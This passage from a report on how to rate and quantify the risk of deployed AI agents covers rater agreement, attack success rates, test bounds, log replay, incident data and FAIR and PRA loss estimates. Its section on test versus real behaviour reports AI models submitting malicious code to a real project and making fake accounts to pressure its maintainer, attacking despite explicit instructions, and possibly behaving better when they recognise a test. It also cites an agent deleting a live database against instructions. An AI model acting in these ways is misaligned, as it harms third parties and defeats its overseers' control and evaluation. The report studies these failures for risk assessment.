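Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on what raters are asked. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on skills for medical research agents without first practising on shared examples. They chose the same rank for only 37% of the skills, and their weighted kappa was 0.27. Agreement was much higher in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which is separate from the AURA scoring method. Three people had the narrower task of labelling the safety of agents' actions in test scenarios, and they reached 89% agreement and an alpha of 0.76.

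AI models used as raters show a similar pattern. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI judges reached alphas of 0.53 to 0.71 on categories they could recognise from specific wording, such as a drug dose, but 0.31 and 0.19 on two categories that required clinical judgement. This supports Murphy and Matthews' idea of asking reviewers about things they can check.

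### Two decades of CVSS

CVSS has official instructions, worked examples and thousands of professional users, so its record gives some idea of what agent ratings could achieve with time. That record is not very encouraging. In 2015 Holm and Afridi found that 38% of the ratings in their survey had a different severity label from the one in the official US database.

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate four software flaws each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said an attacker could exploit it over a network and 30% said the attack was local. Answers on "scope", meaning whether a flaw in one component affects others, split about 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers analysed, with almost no agreement beyond chance.

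Individual participants also changed their ratings over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of those 59 gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed. Better communication between raters wouldn't have helped, because each person's ratings were compared only with their own earlier ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem for CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had told them cause arguments. The flaws were of common types, however. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. At least one participant wanted a low score and chose an arbitrary value for one metric to get it, which a formula does little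 to prevent.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) looks at the many organisations that publish CVSS scores, rather than at individual raters, and checks whether each one gives the same score to flaws with identical descriptions. Oracle, which has many such flaws, is consistent. Many others have too few for a firm conclusion. This kind of consistency is enough for a company that wants to rank its own agents, but two companies can each be consistent and still disagree.

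Companies that use different methods can expect even less agreement. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other systems for rating software flaws. After the researchers sorted the scores into categories, kappa between CVSS and each of the others was about zero. This is partly because the systems measure different things. One, for example, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw.

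### Where experts differ most

Training and a detailed rubric don't always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written description of every score and spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. Alpha was still about zero for both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

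A narrow spread of scores may partly explain this, since one psychiatrist's averages for severity and likelihood were both above 4.7 out of 5. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists also applied different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on whether they made the AI's limits clear, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

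More practice probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because both psychiatrists understood the question and gave considered answers. Jafari and colleagues warn against averaging such scores, since the average may match nobody's standard. Whoever writes a shared rating method could instead choose one of the two rules and state it. Everyone would then apply the same rule, though some people would think it was the wrong one.

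The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood were also closely correlated, at 0.91. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of each reply and used it for both scores. If reviewers of AI agents do the same, a form that asks for likelihood and severity separately collects less information than it appears to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, which surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk to society rather than about individual agents. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" meant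 more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

After three rounds, the typical expert's expected harm was around "substantial". The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend. The refund agent's raters might well split similarly. They can count everyday errors in the logs, but $40,000 of the $59,200 expected loss comes from the shared trick, which they have to imagine.

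The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and they agreed less often on the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This suggests that raters may also struggle to agree on "medium", the label companies would most need to agree on if most of their agents are neither trivial nor alarming.

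### A test across companies

The raters in these studies had less to disagree about than a company's own reviewers would. Raters in the AIVSS test all read the same descriptions, and the two assessors used the same files. The CVSS users came from many organisations, but they rated short descriptions that someone else had written. A company's reviewer has to decide what the deployment includes, find the relevant documents and judge whether the safeguards work, and may also want the agent to launch.

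Research on criminal cases suggests that this last difference matters. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders with standard risk-assessment tools. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores.

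A test for AI agents could borrow that design. Each agent would get six raters from outside the company that owns it, two in each of these groups:

| Group | What the raters work from | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary raters | A completed one-page record and a short evidence file | None |
| Document raters | The owner's own documents, settings and logs | None |
| Interested raters | The same material as the document raters | One earns a bonus if the agent gets a low rating, the other if it gets a high one |

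The test would then run as follows:

1. The organisers choose about 100 live agents from at least ten companies, with a good spread of expected risk. The 25 threats in the AIVSS test left an interval for alpha almost half a point wide, and four times as many cases should roughly halve it.
2. They add a few altered copies, such as the refund agent with a limit of $20,000 instead of $200. If raters give both versions the same label, the method is missing something important.
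3. They decide in advance how much agreement would count as a success.
4. All the raters study the same manual and practise on the same examples, none of which appear in the test.
5. Each rater works alone and writes down what they are rating, which safeguards they count, every input and the final label.
6. The organisers collect the label that the owner's staff gave the agent before launch, which the raters haven't seen.
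7. They publish the full table of labels with exact agreement and alpha, and count how often two raters' labels would have led to different decisions about approval.
8. Some of the raters repeat their ratings nine months later.

If the summary raters disagree, the rubric is unclear. If they agree but the document raters don't, the problem is in finding and interpreting the evidence, and a standard record would probably help. If the interested raters' scores differ in the direction that would earn them bonuses, the method leaves too much room for raters' interests to affect their scores. The owners' labels would show whether this also happens in practice. They might be systematically lower than the outsiders', which a single agreement figure could easily hide.

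At three hours per rating, the main round would take 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year. Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle than the workload, because companies would have to show outsiders their logs and their agents' weak points. A regulator or industry body could hold the files. Bank supervisors already run exercises in which several banks estimate the risk of the same assets.

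### Agreement is not validity

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that a rating is valid, meaning that it tracks the harm it is meant to measure. For example, the refund agent's $200 limit applies to each payment, but every reviewer might assume it applies to each order. They may then all rate the agent's risk as low and miss that it could refund more than $200 on one order by making several payments.

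Something like this happened in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), where three AI models graded the severity of agents' harmful actions. Their alpha was 0.91, higher than in the AIVSS test. But whenever an attack escalated over several steps to level 6 on the scale, all three models rated it level 4. They rated the worst single action and did not account for a later step that made it more serious. Adding more models that make the same error would have raised confidence in the wrong rating.

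The 111 matches in the AIVSS test have the same limitation. The raters matched the bands of one earlier rater, who could have been wrong about how dangerous the threats were. Wunder and colleagues checked answers against a firmer standard, the official CVSS guidance, but a score that follows the guidance correctly may still not predict damage.

Agreement is still necessary. If two raters give the same agent different labels on the same scale, at least one of them is wrong, and a company that relies on either label is partly relying on luck. But raters may agree only because the questions are easy. They could agree perfectly on how many tools each agent has, and that count might be a poor predictor of losses.

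To test validity, the organisers could follow the 100 agents for a year and compare the labels with what each agent cost its owner and customers. One company might wait ten years to see an event like the refund agent's shared trick, but if each of the 100 agents had a one-in-ten chance of a large loss each year, the organisers could expect about ten in the first year.

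## Gathering evidence from tests, logs and incidents

A company that has to rate its refund agent today can't wait a year to see what the agent costs, but it can test the agent, read the logs it already has, and look up what went wrong with other companies' agents. All of these are better than guessing at likelihood, but they provide different evidence. A test gives a failure rate under conditions the tester chose. Logs give a rate under real conditions, but only for the agent as it was at the time. An incident report shows that a failure is possible and how much harm it did, but usually not how often it happens.

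### What a success rate measures

A failure rate is the share of trials in which an agent does something it shouldn't, such as refunding the wrong amount. Testers who attack the agent on purpose report an attack success rate instead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this name is misleading because the rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the goal is to get a refund on a stranger's order, one tester may send a single message, while another sends 400 and counts a success if any of them works.

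The chance of at least one success grows with repeated tries, just as the chance of a rare event grows over a year of cases. In one comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack and 31% for an older one against the same model, but they had allowed the new attack 392 responses per goal and the older one only one. If the tries are independent, a trick that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

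Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up but no attack technique. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 attack techniques on the same model, and the best scored 88%, though with a different judge of success. The model dates from 2023, but repeating a request gives any agent whose answers vary more chances to comply.

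A useful test of the refund agent would allow as many tries as the live system does. If the company locks an account after five refused requests, a trick that works 1% of the time succeeds on about 5% of accounts. If customers can try 100 times, it succeeds on about 63%. A determined thief can still get more tries by opening more accounts.

Attackers also differ in how much effort they put into each attempt. AISI and the security company Irregular found that AI agents succeed at more cyber tasks when testers give them larger computing budgets. A test with a small computing budget can therefore make an attack look harder than it is.

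An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks, so a vendor could accurately advertise different rates for the same agent. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 0.1% of simple requests and 5% of disputed ones. If half the test cases are disputed, its failure rate in testing is 2.55%. If only 2% of live cases are disputed, its failure rate in use is about 0.2%.

Some test cases don't measure what they are supposed to. The 160 requests above included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. They judged seven borderline and two clearly allowed, so a model could get a bad score on this set for giving help that the policy allows.

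Finally, someone has to decide whether each trial was a failure, and this judge is often another AI model. If the judge catches a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless trials, the reported rate will on average be

c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on both. Their measured rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

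False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If the refund agent's true failure rate is 0.2%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of harmless cases, the reported rate is about 1.2%, nearly six times too high. The company should probably have a person check every flagged case, which is practical when there are only a few.

These problems are smaller when the same tester compares two versions of one agent. Ghosh and colleagues did this with an NVIDIA research assistant, recording 2,596 security test runs without defences and 2,600 with them. A company could test the refund agent the same way to find out how much a safeguard should lower the residual risk rating.

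### Measuring ordinary mistakes

Many of the refund agent's errors involve no attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in 15 models. One of their two sets of tasks simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. (They used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.) They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that sometimes failed.

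The repeated runs show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks, which can't be seen from its average success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may always fail the same fifth of its tasks, or it may fail any task one time in five. The company could pass the tasks that an agent always fails to staff, but it wouldn't know which tasks to pass on if any of them might fail. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

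The study found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy had risen considerably. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the most recent models broke the rules much less often. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already have successors, so the exact figures are dated. The method would still suit the refund agent well if the company separately tested its resistance to attacks, which the study excludes.

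Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide a rare catastrophe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. If the refund agent opened another customer's order before paying the right refund, a test that checked only the payment would record a success.

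### What a clean test shows

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 trials without a wrongful refund. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that wrongly pays one case in 500, or 240 a year, would pass the same test 55% of the time.

When a test finds no failures, evaluators usually calculate how high the true failure rate could be before that result became implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n.

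| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 120,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12 |
| 360,000 | 0.0008% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But to claim fewer than one failure a year from tests alone, a company would need 360,000 trials without a failure, as many cases as the agent handles in three years. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, or from 1,200 to nearly 1,900 cases a year.

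The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound for 300 clean trials doubles to about 2%. Repeated runs can also make the bound look lower than it should be. If the 300 trials are 100 scenarios run three times each, and the three runs of a scenario always end the same way, the company effectively has 100 trials and a bound of about 3%.

Above all, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. The refund agent's shared trick depends on wording that customers haven't discovered yet. Thousands of typical conversations would provide almost no evidence of how likely they are to find it, so the company also needs testers who look for it.

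### Does test behaviour carry over to real use?

An incident at AISI shows how hard this question is to answer. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

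Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Across all the models involved, AISI's August report, quoted by Willison, counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two exercises. These are proper rates, but they apply to unusual conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off.

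AISI then investigated whether the behaviour was more general. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
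|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

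GPT-5.5's result is probably less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, even though the formula gives it a smaller upper bound because it has more clean runs. According to its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

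A model's beliefs about the test can distort the rates in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, the 32% rate overstates how often it would attack in real use. The newer Anthropic models often suspected the exercise was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising the test.

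Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators against discarding runs in which a model calls its surroundings simulated, because models also say this about real settings. Mythos 5, for example, described the maintainer it was attacking as simulated, and OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from working agents.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. In a replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the notes also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

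*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in older models. The models recognised more than 98% of risky actions from a short description, but acted safely in fewer than 26% of the same situations. The researchers had picked situations in which agents had already done something risky, so the second figure does not show how often agents act safely in normal use. The gap still matters because a vendor could present either figure as evidence about safety.

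None of these percentages applies to the refund agent, which has different tools and a different job. Järviniemi and colleagues limit their findings to cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to build tests that predict real behaviour. But the company can check its own tests against errors common enough to count. If the tests predict wrongful refunds in 0.2% of cases and they occur in 2% of live cases, the company has little reason to trust the tests on rarer failures. If the two rates match, it has somewhat more reason to trust them, although a model may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

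### What existing logs can settle

Logs record real customers' requests and show how many cases the agent handled, but they don't reveal every error. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, but one who receives $80 by mistake probably won't. A company that counts only complaints would therefore misjudge both the number and the kind of mistakes.

An audit of randomly chosen cases would fix much of this. If staff check 3,000 cases and find six wrongful refunds, the estimated rate is 0.2%, or 240 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 520. That range is wide, but readers can see how uncertain the estimate is, which they can't do with a rating of "medium".

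Logs are harder to use when the company wants to change the agent. AGENT-RISK, the method of Zhao and colleagues, replays each recorded episode up to the first point where the new rule would have acted differently. An episode then falls into one of three cases:

- **Agreement.** The new rule never acts differently, so the recorded outcome still holds.
- **Stop.** The new rule would have ended the episode. Any harm before that point still counts, and the company has to declare how it values the stop itself, for example as a failed task.
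- **Continuation.** The agent would have carried on in a way that the log doesn't cover. The company needs similar recorded cases or new runs. Otherwise, it can only work out the best and worst possible results.

Suppose the company adds a check that refuses suspicious refunds. If a refusal ends the conversation, the log from before the change can show most of what would have happened. If the agent can try again, it might offer store credit, ask for a photograph or split the refund into two smaller ones. The old log can't show which it would do, because the agent never received a refusal before the check was added.

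Zhao and colleagues tested the method on agents that carried out computer tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. They defined harm as breaking a written policy. They used one log of 7,200 episodes to try to predict the effect of two gates. Each gate would refuse actions that a monitoring model scored as too risky and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that the harm rate was at most 25% and the success rate at least 37%.

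| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would step in | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, since both ranges include 25%. Zhao and colleagues restored the sandbox to its saved state just before each block and ran the agent from there. They reached the same decisions as with the live runs, with half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide on both gates reliably. A simpler calculation, which treated every refusal as the end of the episode, gave a harm rate of 24.45% for gate 1 and would have led them to approve it by mistake.

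Even for a gate that simply stops the agent, a log can omit the timing needed to work out how many errors the gate would have prevented. Suppose 240 of the refund agent's conversations last year included a wrongful refund, and a new gate would have stopped the agent in 150 of them. If the agent always paid the refund before the point where the gate would have stopped it, the gate would have prevented none of the wrongful refunds. If it always paid after that point, the gate would have prevented 150 and left 90. When a log records that a wrongful refund occurred but not when, the number left could be anywhere from 90 to 240, and collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

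Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on 300 episodes. With harm recorded at each step, they could show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep the harm rate to 6.4% or less. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%. The gate was the same in both calculations, so a company with poor logs could get a worse rating for an equally safe agent.

The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than predicted from the logs. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, so the old log couldn't be used to predict how it would behave. Their agents also came from a single family of fairly small models and weren't trying to evade oversight.

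Raising the refund agent's limit from $200 to $500 would involve both difficulties. The log shows what staff decided about larger refunds, not what the agent would have done. A higher limit may also attract people who wouldn't have lied for $200. The company could run the agent on old requests for $200 to $500 without letting it pay, and compare its decisions with those of the staff. It would still have to estimate how customers would react to the higher limit.

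### Incidents without a count of uses

Public incident databases cover failures that a company hasn't seen in its own tests or logs. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors collect reports, mostly from the news, and group those about the same event. They record what happened, who built and deployed the system, and who was harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

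Incident reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. A rater whose list of possible failures omits such events should add them. But raters can't calculate a failure rate from these reports, because they don't include how many times people had used either agent without trouble.

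Incident counts can rank agents in the wrong order if they don't include how many cases each agent handled. If one refund agent has ten reported incidents in 10 million cases and another has two in 100,000, the second agent's rate is 20 times as high, but a buyer who sees only the counts would choose it. For the same reason, a rise in reported incidents from one year to the next doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third.

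A company with complete logs can supply its own denominator for an incident rate, but it has to choose one carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts it had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

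The first scan found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the wider one found one per 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where a similar break-in was much less likely. All four incidents happened in tests with a faulty setup and without the usual cyber safeguards, so neither rate is the chance that a customer's agent will do the same.

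Reporting is also skewed. Journalists prefer events that are strange or expensive, or that involve a famous company. A business that discovers a costly error has legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of looking worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. A business that keeps poor logs may never discover its errors. The refund agent's 240 wrongful refunds a year would almost certainly never reach an incident database. The shared trick might, especially if customers posted it online, so the database would include the rare event but miss the common one.

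People who rank risks therefore have a reason to rely on expert opinion as well as incidents. OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks for applications built on language models reportedly gives practitioners' votes 75% of the weight and incident data 25%. With those weights, a risk that scored 9 out of 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident data would get 7.0. It would rank above a risk that scored 4 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, which would get 5.5, even though the second risk had done more recorded damage.

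This may be sensible while the incident data is so patchy, and experts can anticipate attacks that haven't happened yet. But such a ranking mostly reflects what practitioners think, and their views may come partly from the same news stories as the incident data. The company could use the ranking to decide what to test first, but it shouldn't use it to estimate how often its own refund agent will fail.

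## Estimating frequency and loss in numbers

A company that has tested its agent and audited its logs can state how often it expects each harmful event, how much the event would cost and how uncertain both figures are, instead of turning the results into a label. A buyer or insurer can then use the figures directly and see which ones to dispute.

### The refund agent's annual loss

Suppose the company has fixed the refund agent's most common mistakes. In a new audit of 10,000 cases, staff found five wrongful refunds, a rate of 0.05%. Each one costs $120, including the staff time to sort it out. The company also now locks accounts after repeated refused requests, so it now puts the chance of a mass exploit of the shared trick at only 2% a year. But it has realised that 5,000 people could use the trick over a weekend, which would cost $1 million.

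| Event | How often | Cost each time | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund | 60 times a year (0.05% of 120,000 cases) | $120 | $7,200 |
| Mass exploit | 2% chance each year | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $27,200 |

The expected loss is $27,200 a year, but a typical year costs about $7,200, and one year in fifty costs just over $1 million. The average is useful for deciding what to spend on safeguards. For example, an alarm that halves the chance of the exploit saves $10,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying for $3,000. The bad year matters more to a company that couldn't survive losing $1 million.

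A small shop that used the same agent for 1,200 cases a year would have the same 0.05% error rate, but it could expect only 0.6 wrongful refunds a year and a routine loss of $72, a hundredth of the larger company's. In about 55% of years it would have no wrongful refunds, although its agent is no safer. A rating therefore has to give the error rate and the exposure separately, because a buyer who saw only the $72 would think the shop had a much better agent, and an insurer couldn't work out the loss from the error rate alone.

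The loss from the exploit may not shrink in proportion to the number of cases, because it depends on how much money the agent can pay out before someone stops it. If the shop's payment account would also let 5,000 refunds through, the shop's expected loss is $20,072 a year, about three-quarters of the larger company's, though it handles a hundredth as many cases.

### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing cyber risk in money. The analyst starts by describing one loss event precisely, such as fraudsters using a shared form of words to collect refunds. The basic formula is

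annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude.

The analyst then breaks down frequency and magnitude. Frequency is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, which FAIR calls vulnerability. Vulnerability depends on how the attackers' skill compares with the strength of the defences. Magnitude includes primary losses, such as the refunds, and secondary losses, which arise when customers, courts or regulators react.

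Analysts rarely know these figures exactly, so they usually enter a range for each. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

For the refund agent's exploit, the company might expect one serious attempt every five years and think one attempt in ten would succeed. That gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 exploits a year, or roughly the 2% chance in the table.

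The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the method to AI agents. It borrows Meta's rule of thumb that an agent should do no more than two of three things in one session: read untrusted material, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. The FAIR Institute puts vulnerability to a targeted attack close to 1 for an agent that does all three without human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent does all three. Setting its vulnerability at 1 would raise the exploit's expected loss from $20,000 to $200,000 a year. That is probably too high, because fooling the agent once gets a thief only $200, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the vulnerability figure.

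The FAIR Institute's main example is an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The example assumes that 0.5% of scans lead to a threatening or defamatory email, that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000, and that the total is $6 million to $12 million a year. These figures are inconsistent. An error rate of 0.5% on 500 scans a day gives 2.5 bad emails a day, but the FAIR Institute counts 2.5 a week. Even at 2.5 a week, the annual cost would be $6.5 million to $32.5 million. At 2.5 a day, it would be about $46 million to $228 million.

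The example then adds a person who approves each email and some technical controls, which together reduce the estimated loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. These safeguards would have to prevent more than 99% of the loss, which seems optimistic if reviewers approve emails by reflex. The FAIR Institute presents the case as an illustration and doesn't compare the result with any real agent's losses.

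### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers work out the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, and multiply the probabilities in each sequence.

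For the refund agent, the sequence might be:

1. A group of fraudsters makes a serious attempt (0.2 times a year).
2. It finds a form of words that reliably works (50%).
3. Staff don't notice until the agent has paid 5,000 refunds (20%).

The result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, the same as before, but the company can now see what a safeguard would change. An alarm that cut the last figure from 20% to 2% would reduce the chance of the $1 million loss to 0.2% a year, even if the agent remained just as easy to fool.

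*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main difficulty as dividing AI systems into components, as engineers do with power stations. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators and breakers, but nobody has such rates for the parts of a neural network. An AI system may also fail in a way its designers never considered and so didn't include in any diagram.

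Their version starts with a systematic search for hazards, in which assessors review the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, including harm that spreads through society, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

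Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Unlike "low" and "high", these bands have numerical limits, so an assessor can multiply them. If the company could estimate only that the exploit has a 1% to 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $300,000 to $3 million, its expected loss would be between $3,000 and $300,000 a year. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, which at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

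*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the PRA for AI project's website, acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Assessors may choose inconsistent probabilities for events without a precedent, and the workbook's examples may anchor their thinking. The method can miss risks that nobody has foreseen, and fast progress in AI can make an assessment outdated. A thorough assessment also takes considerable time and expertise. Estimates about catastrophes are hard to check because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

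### Linking expert estimates to test results

A test score doesn't give a probability of loss, so someone has to estimate how the two are related. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), early work by the non-profit SaferAI, argues that these estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgement at first, and notes that US nuclear regulators also use expert estimates.

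SaferAI's later and larger project deals with criminals and states that use AI for cyberattacks, not with companies' own agents. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each one, they calculated

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these figures for attackers with little or no help from AI. Then they chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks and asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete each task.

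Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each figure, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The scenario had ten figures and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. That was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts for the other scenarios.

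A simulation then combined the experts' answers. Each run took all its values from a single expert, so it never mixed a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers with an optimist's estimate of the damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI.

The other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, show how easily such models can mislead. Their estimated losses fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had. That alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the model uses a distribution whose average is

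(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

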